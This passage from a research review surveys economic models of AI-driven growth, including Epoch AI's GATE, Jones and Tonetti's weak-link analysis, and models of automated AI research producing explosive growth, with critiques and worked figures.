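| Yearly discount on future welfare | 5% | 3% to 7% |

With the default settings, the planner immediately invests a fifth of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model. Even with conservative settings, the economy can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows 6 to 60 percent a year, which is 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3 percent. Anthropic's scenarios paper cites both GATE and Davidson's model as benchmarks for its extreme case.

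Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal AI investment for 2025 even higher, at $25 trillion. In the default simulation, world output grows 23 percent in 2027. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

The spending comes years before most of the benefits. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value, so the planner accepts enormous costs to reach it sooner. Under GATE's cost formula, spending $20 trillion on chips in the first year, a hundred times the roughly $200 billion that the paper gives as actual spending, would buy only about four times as many chips.

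### Which settings matter most

The timing depends heavily on when automation starts and how much more training it takes to finish. By default, automation happens over the last 55 percent of the orders of magnitude between the early-2025 training run and full automation. The table shows the results of GATE's equations for other values within the allowed ranges.

| Setting | Growth in training before AI automates new tasks | Growth in training before full automation |
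|---|---|---|
| Default | 230-fold | 200 million-fold |
| Full automation takes 10³³ operations | 6-fold | 63,000-fold |
| Full automation takes 10⁴¹ operations | 24,000-fold | 6 trillion-fold |
| Automation happens over the last 40% | 10,000-fold | 200 million-fold |
| Automation happens over the last 80% | Already begun | 200 million-fold |

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried several of these settings in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. Lowering one setting from 55 percent to 40 percent moved the start of the boom from 2027 to 2028, which made them suspicious because nobody knows the right value. By their reading, full automation arrives between 2035 and 2040 in the default case and after 2050 if it requires 10⁴¹ operations. Even with the most pessimistic settings Benzell could enter, world growth reached 10 percent in 2030. He objected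 that a tool for exploring scenarios should allow one in which growth does not take off.

Complementarity between tasks restrains growth less than Potlogea and Ho had expected. One reason is that people whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks and ease the bottleneck there. The next table shows how high effective labor could rise if digital workers became unlimited on every automated task. Each figure is a multiple of the level when 10 percent of tasks are automated.

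| Tasks automated | σ = 0.61, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers cannot move | σ = 0.17, workers move | σ = 0.17, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 16 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 264 | 29 | 14 | 1.6 |

If workers can move, automation brings sizable gains even at the lowest σ that GATE allows. If they cannot and σ is very low, automation brings almost no gain until it is nearly complete. Neither extreme is realistic, because some people change occupation when machines take over their work, but doing so takes time and often retraining.

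Potlogea and Ho tested the results by adding three optional restraints to the model at once: workers could not change tasks, developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and the planner saw a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

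This test is weaker than it sounds. It left σ at 0.61, so it did not combine immobile workers with very strong complementarity. The restraint on research divides research spending by ten in the planner's calculations, but with λ at 0.14 that lowers the expected gain in efficiency by only 28 percent, and the restraint does not apply to chips. The uncertainty also affects only the planner's expectations. In every GATE simulation, AI eventually learns every task, so automation never stops at 30 percent as the planner fears it might.

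The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. Suppose the automated share rises from 10 to 30 percent, σ is 0.61 and workers can move. If the rise takes two years, output can grow by up to 23 percent a year even without new capital. If it takes 20 years, it adds at most about 3 percent a year, even if capital keeps pace with effective labor. The finding that growth can exceed 20 percent with 30 percent of tasks automated therefore applies only to an economy that automates about as fast as the simulated one. Automating that fast requires the planner's enormous investment.

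### The missing $25 trillion

No economy has invested on that scale. Potlogea and Ho compare the $25 trillion with OpenAI's Stargate project, whose announced investment of $500 billion was among the largest at the time. They call 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such growth at around one in a thousand.

Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap. AI companies capture only part of the benefits they create, though the restraint on research barely changes the first year's investment. Adding uncertainty about automation lowers AI investment in that year from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above the actual level. Investors may also fear regulation or special taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or follow one another. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho don't settle on one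 explanation, but they think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

That inference is weak, because the planner's choice shows what would be best if GATE's assumptions were true and known. Investors have good reason to doubt several of them, above all that enough compute will eventually automate every task. Low investment could be a mistake or a sensible response to that doubt. The gap still makes the near-term growth figures unusable as forecasts, because they depend on money that nobody has spent. Epoch AI says in its documentation that GATE's outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

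The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, called the planner a reasonable place to start but wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and other distortions would change the path. Companies ignore some benefits of their research, so they invest too little. But they also ignore some of the dangers, such as loss of control over weapons, and a race for monopoly profits could make them invest too much. Benzell points out that rival laboratories duplicate one another's training, while the planner pays for each advance once. By GATE's arithmetic this duplication matters little, because splitting compute among five laboratories would leave each with 0.7 orders of magnitude less, while 8.3 orders of magnitude separate the first training run from full automation.

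While Epoch AI was still developing GATE, Benzell raised a more basic objection to how the planner saves. Automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do, and government deficits also change national saving. A model with a single household that receives all the world's income cannot represent either effect. Benzell suggested letting users choose the saving rate, which would also make it easier to see how much of the boom comes from technology and how much from the willingness to save.

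### What GATE leaves out

GATE uses one value of σ for every pair of tasks in the economy. Benzell found it absurd to estimate how well trimming a hedge can replace pouring a latte. He thinks most pairs of tasks can replace each other fairly easily, but that a minority of close complements hold back output. He therefore recommends a low σ, even though it would be too low for the average pair.

Golub expects σ to change as AI improves. An AI system that handles routine work makes experienced professionals more valuable, but a later system may supervise or replace them. Golub also noted that GATE doesn't include new tasks for people, the same omission that removes workers' long-run protection in Korinek and Suh's model. His example of a new task was taking part in trials of drugs that AI develops. He asked for a fuller discussion of how the omission affects GATE's main qualitative predictions.

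Another gap in GATE is its treatment of physical work. In the model, digital workers can replace miners and cleaners as completely as programmers, using only compute. Epoch AI acknowledged in the launch post that such work would probably require robots. Fradkin pointed out that factories have not yet electrified the world's cars, and that robots may be about as complex to build. GATE also assumes that AI starts doing a task as soon as it is able to. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a commentary on the model, objects that because GATE leaves out legal, regulatory and social friction, it offers little guidance on what to expect if growth does not take off.

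Other omissions make growth too slow. The productivity of the economy outside AI, A, stays constant, so AI never invents a better engine or drug. Nor does it help existing machines run better, for example by deciding when to heat and cool a warehouse. Some AI researchers also consider GATE far too conservative because it rules out a scenario in which software improves itself rapidly while the rest of the economy grows modestly.

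Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. They reject near-certainty either way about explosive growth, but find the confident skeptics especially hard to understand, since a standard growth model with AI added so often produces a boom. The boom is less surprising given that every simulation eventually includes full automation. A skeptic who doubts that assumption can accept all of GATE's other equations and still expect slow growth.

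Results near and after full automation need particular caution. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues held A constant partly because letting AI raise it could make growth accelerate without limit, which their method of finding the best plan cannot handle. Growth therefore levels off after full automation, and they say it is untested whether this would still happen in a model with faster invention. The calculations also become more prone to error at that stage. By default, a hundredfold rise in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 800 times less to the household, so a good plan and a slightly better one score almost the same. Benzell looked at the years after full automation and found that GDP growth no longer seemed meaningful. Epoch AI built in checks for such errors and advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

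## How much the remaining human tasks hold back output

In GATE, AI eventually learns every task. If it doesn't, the question is how much the economy would gain when machines do most tasks extremely well and people do the rest. The Stanford economists Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion, and Christopher Tonetti have studied this in the most detail. They argue that the tasks left to people would slow growth for decades, even if machines improve rapidly. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued their working paper, *Past Automation and Future AI*, in November 2026, after several drafts with different numbers.

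### Unlimited output of some tasks

Suppose AI could do certain tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, while the amount of every other task stayed the same. If those tasks receive a share s of all spending and σ is below one, total output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, and the economy behaves like a team that does the steps of a job one after another. If the job takes 100 minutes and AI eliminates 50 of them, the team finishes twice as many jobs a day. If AI eliminates 90, the team finishes ten times as many. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so by the same calculation, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2 percent larger.

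Members whose steps AI has taken over could also help with the remaining steps. With half the work gone and twice as many people on the rest, the job takes 25 minutes, and output quadruples instead of doubling. In general, moving all the freed labor and capital to the remaining tasks changes the exponent to 1/(1−σ). The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of spending on unlimited tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.3, inputs move | σ = 0.5, inputs move |
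|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 27 | 100 |

The choice of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, makes little difference to output if only software is automated, but a large difference if half the economy or more is. But at σ = 1, unlimited output of even a single task would make total output infinite.

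In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to all work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they assume is half of labor income, or a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, an unlimited supply of this work raises output by about 19 percent. Jones published a similar example in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which the journal's managing editor describes in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In that example, cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs, and replacing it with AI also raises GDP by 19 percent, which is the formula's result when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, the same AI would double GDP.

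The gains are this small only if displaced office workers produce nothing else. If they took up the remaining human jobs in the March example, and did them as well as the people already doing them, the gain would be 48 percent instead of 19. The tasks that machines already do would then keep the gain from being larger. Retraining a third or more of the workforce would take years, so the lower figure is closer to the short-run effect and the higher one to the long-run effect.

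The idea of weak links owes much to economist Michael Kremer, who named a 1993 theory of development after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea of weak links to computers. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

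### How much past growth came from automation

To put numbers on the argument, Jones and Tonetti went back to US data since 1950. In their model,

TFP growth = b + k × g

where k is capital's share of income and g is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline b covers people getting better at their tasks and everything unrelated to either factor, such as better products.

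For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the March draft puts TFP growth at 1.2 percent a year, k at 0.35 and g at 3.6 percentage points. The faster improvement of machines therefore accounts for about 1.3 points (0.35 × 3.6), which leaves a baseline of −0.1.

That baseline is what remains of labor's measured productivity growth in the whole economy, 2.3 percent a year, after subtracting the part that arose because automation concentrated workers on fewer tasks. If firms automate 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is 0.3, this concentration adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points a year. That leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at the tasks themselves. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because official statistics already remove the effect of more schooling. They also doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at inverting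 matrices or writing essays today than in 1950.

No agency records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate automation. They had it list tasks that mattered in an industry both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do, then estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

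They also assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. Under this assumption, g is at least 3.6 points.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing to output. The economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth, so TFP would have risen by about 12 percent over the 73 years instead of 140 percent.

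| Sector | Automation stops in | TFP growth a year | Machines' faster improvement (g) | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

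The 87 percent figure includes all later improvements in how well machines do the tasks that firms automated after 1950, because switching a task from people to machines brings no gain by itself.

This accounting depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates. If firms automated half as fast as it estimated, g for private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that stopping automation would have slowed growth much. The results also depend on σ. The lost share is 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and 134 percent when it is 0.5. At 0.5, TFP would have fallen since 1950 if automation had stopped, and the baseline drops to −0.9 percent a year. People and everything else apart from machines are unlikely to have got worse that quickly, so either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation.

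In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In that draft, they estimated g at 5 points or more and found that essentially all growth would be lost without automation. According to Balsinde's (2026) summary of their February talk, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, automation accounted for around half of past growth. The finding that automation mattered a great deal is therefore more believable than any one percentage.

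### Two simulations of the future

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output again. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. They assume that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a value they chose by introspection.

In one simulation, past trends continue and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), include later results and label the second simulation "Moore's Law Everywhere".

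| Result | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the past: income per person in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Like the computer industry: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Like the computer industry: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Like the computer industry: income per person in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 2.4 times as high | 3.2 times as high |

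In the slower simulation, growth rises from 2 percent to about 2.6 percent around 2060 and 3 percent around 2080. In the January draft, the gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent. Changes between drafts have hardly affected the slow path but have altered the fast one considerably.

The dates in the fast simulation are better understood as years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, if that happens. The simulation starts in 2020, with growth of 4.7 percent a year in the May version. Output in US private business grew 2.6 percent in 2025, so any such change has not started yet.

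Each simulation has three variants: machines eventually perform every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If the economy follows its past pattern, the variants look the same for about 75 years. If it behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 in the March draft, unless people keep some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, but the date shows when nothing in the model slows growth any longer.

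### Why growth takes off so late

If σ is 0.5 and workers don't move between tasks, unlimited output of half of all tasks doubles total output. To double it again, machines have to take over half of the remaining tasks, which brings their share to 75 percent. The next doubling requires 87.5 percent. Going from 98 to 99 percent raises output by the same proportion as going from zero to 50. If machines take over a steady number of tasks each year, most of the growth therefore comes at the very end, as Erdil and Besiroglu also argued.

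In the past, firms automated a roughly steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year. By ChatGPT's estimate, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. At the historical pace of 1.7 percent of the remainder a year, cutting that share to 1 percent would take about 170 years. At the computer industry's pace of about 4 percent, it would take about 75 years. The flywheel shortens both times by speeding up automation.

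How much it does so depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / y

Here h is people's yearly improvement at their tasks, x is the fraction of remaining tasks that firms automate each year, and y is the initial growth rate of output, about 3 percent including population growth. Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is above one and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one. The approximation holds for the variant in which the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

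If past trends continue, the value is about (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1; the exact value is 0.95. At the computer industry's pace, it is about 2. With past trends and population growth of 1 percent a year, long-run economic growth is 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to approach that rate. Even the simulation that looks like business as usual therefore eventually leads to faster growth than any country has ever sustained.

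The long-run result is also fragile, and much less well supported than the simulation's slow start, because Φ is so close to one. If σ were 0.5 and the other inputs stayed the same, the approximation would give a Φ of 1.3, and growth would explode. If σ were 0.2, it would give 0.88, and growth would settle at about 7 percent.

Permanent weak links have the opposite effect. Suppose machines can never do 5 percent of tasks but can do the other 95 percent in unlimited amounts. With σ at 0.3, output rises to 3.6 times its initial level if workers stay in their current tasks. After that, output grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, 0.5 percent a year, and labor's share of income rises to 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti suggest that such tasks could include, at least for several decades, calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building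 and running a kindergarten class.

### The evidence on σ

Nobody has measured σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely mostly on estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labor as a whole. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues surveyed these estimates and argue for an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young about 0.4 to 0.5. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this elasticity between capital and labor is an upper limit for σ, so they consider 0.3 a reasonable value.

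These estimates still leave a wide range for σ, however. If the true elasticity between capital and labor is 0.7, it follows only that σ is below 0.7. In the earlier table, the gain from automating 90 percent of spending is 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3 and tenfold when it is 0.5. The estimates also come from past decades, when capital meant buildings, vehicles and machines that needed operators, so they may be a poor guide to capital that can take over an operator's job entirely.

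Computers offer a more direct test. If σ is below one, a task's share of spending should shrink as the task gets cheaper. In the late 1990s, computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent. It has since fallen to about 3 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. With σ above one, both falling prices and the spread of computers to new tasks would have pushed the share up, so the decline is good evidence that σ is below one for computing, though it does not show whether σ is 0.2 or 0.7. The data source dates from 2024, before most of the spending on AI data centers.

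Benzell's objection to GATE, that a single σ cannot describe every pair of tasks, applies to Jones and Tonetti's model as well.

### If AI removed the weak links together

The strongest criticism concerns the pace of automation more than σ. In both simulations, machines take over tasks in an order and at a pace Jones and Tonetti fitted to history. But a system that could learn any job would not need to take over the remaining tasks one by one over decades. If firms automated 20 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the human share would fall from 19 percent to 1 percent in about 15 years, whatever the value of σ.

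Bayesian Investor, a blogger, makes this argument after hearing Jones speak, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast simulation. The blogger thinks AI became general enough about a decade ago to break the historical trend, but was still too small to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. The blogger expects robots to do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, σ would stop mattering, because the remaining weak links would no longer be human labor.

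The criticism of the data is fair, since a trend from 1950 to 2023 cannot show a break that came later. But the claim about σ goes too far, because Bayesian Investor also expects limits such as energy after 2030, and an essential input that grows slowly holds back output whether or not people supply it. The forecast also depends mostly on robots, and the main evidence for them is an extrapolation to physical work from tests of cognitive work, such as METR's time horizons.

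Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model, whose basic parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in the same proportion. In reality, companies would aim their research at bottlenecks. The model itself supports this point, because as other tasks get cheaper, almost all spending goes to the bottlenecks, and the profits would come from removing them. Coey also suggests adding digital workers that firms can buy, as in the models where investment creates labor, and a separate stock of AI ideas so that AI can speed up its own development. But Coey did not build such a model, and concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than working them out.

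The March draft, which came 18 days after Coey's post, presents the computer-industry simulation as "A.I. as a break with the past". This answers part of the criticism, because growth in that simulation accelerates within years. But it doesn't simulate AGI, since even the computer industry automated only about 4 percent of its remaining tasks a year.

In the journal essay, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation, Jones considers both rapid acceleration and business as usual possible over the next 25 to 30 years, and expects the future to fall between them. He thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026. According to the essay's disclosure, the company approached him after he had finished writing it.

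Jones bases his case for delay mainly on history. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defense research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Today radiologists are more numerous and earn more, because they do much more than read scans. He uses the example to show that automating three quarters of a job can raise pay, while automating all of it, as may happen to Uber drivers, lowers pay.

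These examples show how long the last tasks can take to automate when engineers build a separate system for each job. They are weaker evidence about AI that learns many jobs at once, which is what the critics expect. Some find Jones's simulations too tame, but he replies that a change can still be very large even if it takes 30 years instead of five. He also warns that harm may come sooner than the benefits, because raising output requires strengthening nearly every link, while someone using AI to attack the financial system would need to break only one.

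## What happens when AI does research

Jones and Tonetti's flywheel includes research, but they set the pace of research to match decades when people did most of it. Coey wanted a model in which AI also speeds up its own development. Several economists have built such models, and the results depend mainly on how much harder each new idea is to find than the last.

### Why research has to keep growing

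Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, which gives the rate at which technology improves:

growth rate of A = c × R / A^d

A is the level of technology, R is research input (roughly, the number of researchers), c is a constant, and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If d were zero, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady growth forever. When d is positive, every 1 percent improvement in technology makes research about d percent less productive. GATE uses a version of the same equation.

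*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) concluded that ideas were getting harder to find in every area studied. Doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers had therefore doubled a little over four times while density doubled about 21 times, so d for chips is about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, the paper put d at about 3.

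Suppose a country keeps its research input at twice what it would have been. Technology at first improves twice as fast, but ideas get harder to find as it advances, and growth returns to its old path once A^d is also twice what it would have been. Technology ends up 26 percent higher than it would have been if d is 3, and 32 times as high if d is 0.2. To keep technology growing 1 percent a year when d is 3, research input has to grow 3 percent a year, which means doubling every 23 years. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling forever, which is why a new supply of researchers would matter so much.

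Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes this reading of the productivity slowdown and suggests that ideas may just be harder to sell. The true d would then be lower than 3, and automated research would advance technology more, but the extra ideas would be just as hard to sell.

### When growth accelerates without limit

Aghion and colleagues let machines perform research tasks as well as ordinary production. Suppose machines do a share r of research tasks and a share m of the tasks that produce goods, σ is 1, and the number of people stays fixed. If technology improves by 1 percent, output eventually rises by 1/(1−m) percent, because the extra output also pays for more machines. Those machines raise research input by r/(1−m) percent, while ideas have become d percent harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates without limit if

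r/(1−m) > d

In the chapter's example, machines do half of each kind of task and d is 0.5. The left side is 1, twice what the condition requires, so output becomes infinite in finite time even though people still do half the work. But if d is 3 and machines do a third of goods tasks, the left side is only 1.5 even when they do all the research. For growth to explode, they would also have to do more than two thirds of goods tasks. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but may not produce one by itself.

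This condition requires much more than AI helping with research. Below the threshold, AI can still raise the level of technology a great deal, but each round of the feedback loop adds less than the one before.

When research tasks are complements, the condition is stricter still, and an explosion requires machines to take over every task. If automation stops before then, human researchers become the bottleneck, and the level of technology rises but its long-run growth rate does not. Continued automation does help growth, as it does in ordinary production. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, the effect is the same as research staff growing 2 percent a year. With d at 3, that supports technology growth of about 0.7 percent a year.

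Growth that accelerates without limit can look ordinary for decades. Suppose technology grows 2 percent a year at first, and its growth rate rises in proportion to the square root of its level. The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. The equation reaches infinity in year 100, though no economy could follow it that far.

The published proof of the condition has a mistake in its last step. According to a note by Charles Jones on a copy of the chapter, Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones has since added another proof, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

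The chapter also gives reasons why d might stay high for AI researchers. If ideas are harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones, smarter researchers face the same shortage. This would be true even though an AI system that can absorb far more of the literature would largely avoid the years people now need to learn what others have discovered. Some technologies are also close to physical limits. The laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room to improve, whereas computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War. Incentives could weaken too, since a company earns little from an invention that a better one replaces almost at once.

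### Feedback between software, hardware and general technology

A single d for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. If AI works first in fields where ideas have stayed relatively easy to find, such as chip design, growth could explode at a lower level of automation than the whole-economy figure implies. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, examined a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that automated AI engineers would solve all remaining bottlenecks to automating everything else. They published the full model as *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They call growth "explosive" when the growth rate itself keeps rising, not when it passes a particular rate such as 30 percent a year.

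Davidson and colleagues model an economy with several research sectors that make one another more productive. Better AI software gets more research out of each chip, and better hardware provides more computing per dollar, which they call the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which progress in general technology (everything else that raises productivity) increases output, and the economy can spend part of the increase on more computing power for research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

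This simplified table shows how the loops add up. It gives the amount each activity would eventually add to an initial 1 percent rise in effective compute if AI did all the work in that activity. The d for software is a round number chosen for illustration, and the others are estimates by Bloom and colleagues.

| Activity | d | Further gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1% |
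| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5% |
| General research | 3 | 0.5% |
| Producing goods and services | none | 1% |

In general research, technology improves by a third of a percent. Dividing that by labor's share of income gives an increase in output of about half a percent, enough to buy half a percent more compute. If AI does only part of the work in an activity, the gain shrinks in proportion. Growth explodes if the gains add up to more than the original 1 percent.

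With everything automated, the gains add up to 7.5 percent. If AI did the same share of tasks in every activity, the threshold would therefore be 1/7.5, or 13 percent. Davidson and colleagues give the same figure in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column in World Commerce Review, using estimates by Bloom and colleagues and by Anson Ho and colleagues.

Two thirds of the total comes from hardware, where past diminishing returns were mild. The threshold would rise to 20 percent if chip ideas got harder to find twice as quickly as in the past, and to 40 percent if AI did no hardware research. The low threshold therefore depends mostly on whether extra chip research keeps producing gains as it has since the 1970s.

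Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Their model, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified version, the gains total about 1.3 percent, enough for an explosion. But GATE's default settings imply a d for software of about 2.3. With that value, fully automating software research adds only 0.44 percent, and the total is 0.77 percent, too little for an explosion. AI would have to do about 9 percent of the work in other sectors to cause one. The forecast of a singularity within years therefore depends on a narrow range of values for software, although these values barely affect the threshold for equal automation.

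A fixed threshold below 100 percent also requires σ to be at least 1. If tasks are complements and AI stops at 13 percent of them, the other 87 percent eventually limit progress. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough, so the explosion they describe assumes that automation continues.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. The article still considers an explosion probable after research is automated, but argues that the usual evidence for it is weaker than it seems. An 18-fold increase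 in chip researchers over more than 40 years is a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers could do in one year.

### Bottlenecks inside research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion and Charles Jones, calculates how much faster a research team with a fixed budget would make progress if AI improved. His model has no feedback from faster progress to more research, so it isolates the bottlenecks.

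The formula for the wider economy, when output on some tasks is unlimited and labor and capital can move to the rest, also applies to research. Non-labor inputs receive about a third of research spending, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive machines would make research only 2.25 times as fast if they did only the tasks machines already do. But many of those inputs are microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which AI cannot replace. If AI could take over only half of the non-labor inputs, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

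Gains can be much larger when AI takes over tasks that people do now. The next table shows the upper limit, assuming machines are infinitely productive at every automated task.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 75% | 36-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

Benjamin Jones's benchmark for "transformative" AI is making research ten times faster. To meet it, AI would have to do a little over half of the tasks researchers do today, however intelligent it was. If it did 80 percent of them, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as now. Automating more tasks therefore matters more than being brilliant at a few. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The geniuses would not make research ten times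 faster unless they could do at least half of human research tasks from inside the data center.

This figure differs from the 13 percent threshold mostly because the two models were built to answer different questions. Benjamin Jones's formula gives a one-time speedup, and at 13 percent automation research goes at most three times as fast. Davidson and colleagues examine whether such speedups lead to further ones, even if the acceleration takes a long time to become large. The models also use different values of σ. If it is 0.5, crossing 13 percent once is not enough to start an explosion.

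For σ in research, Benjamin Jones relies on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how the output of research teams depends on their individual members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Tasks were complements in every field, and the median σ was about 0.5. This evidence is more direct than estimates for capital and labor in the whole economy, but it comes from differences between people, and a weak team member may limit a project in ways that a slow machine would not. Still, experience with research tools also suggests that tasks are complements. AlphaFold, for example, transformed the prediction of protein shapes, but drug design as a whole sped up much less.

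The limits also vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is cognitive, so a very capable AI system could do almost everything. AI can do less of the work in drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments. These slower fields create a second bottleneck, because the economy needs advances in many fields at once. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

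Even a slower acceleration would have a large effect over time. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, roughly the 1.44-fold case, would make living standards about 50 times as high after 150 years. But all these speed-ups are initial effects. If d is above zero, the growth rate falls back as ideas get harder to find, unless AI keeps improving or taking over more tasks.

### Measurements from inside AI companies

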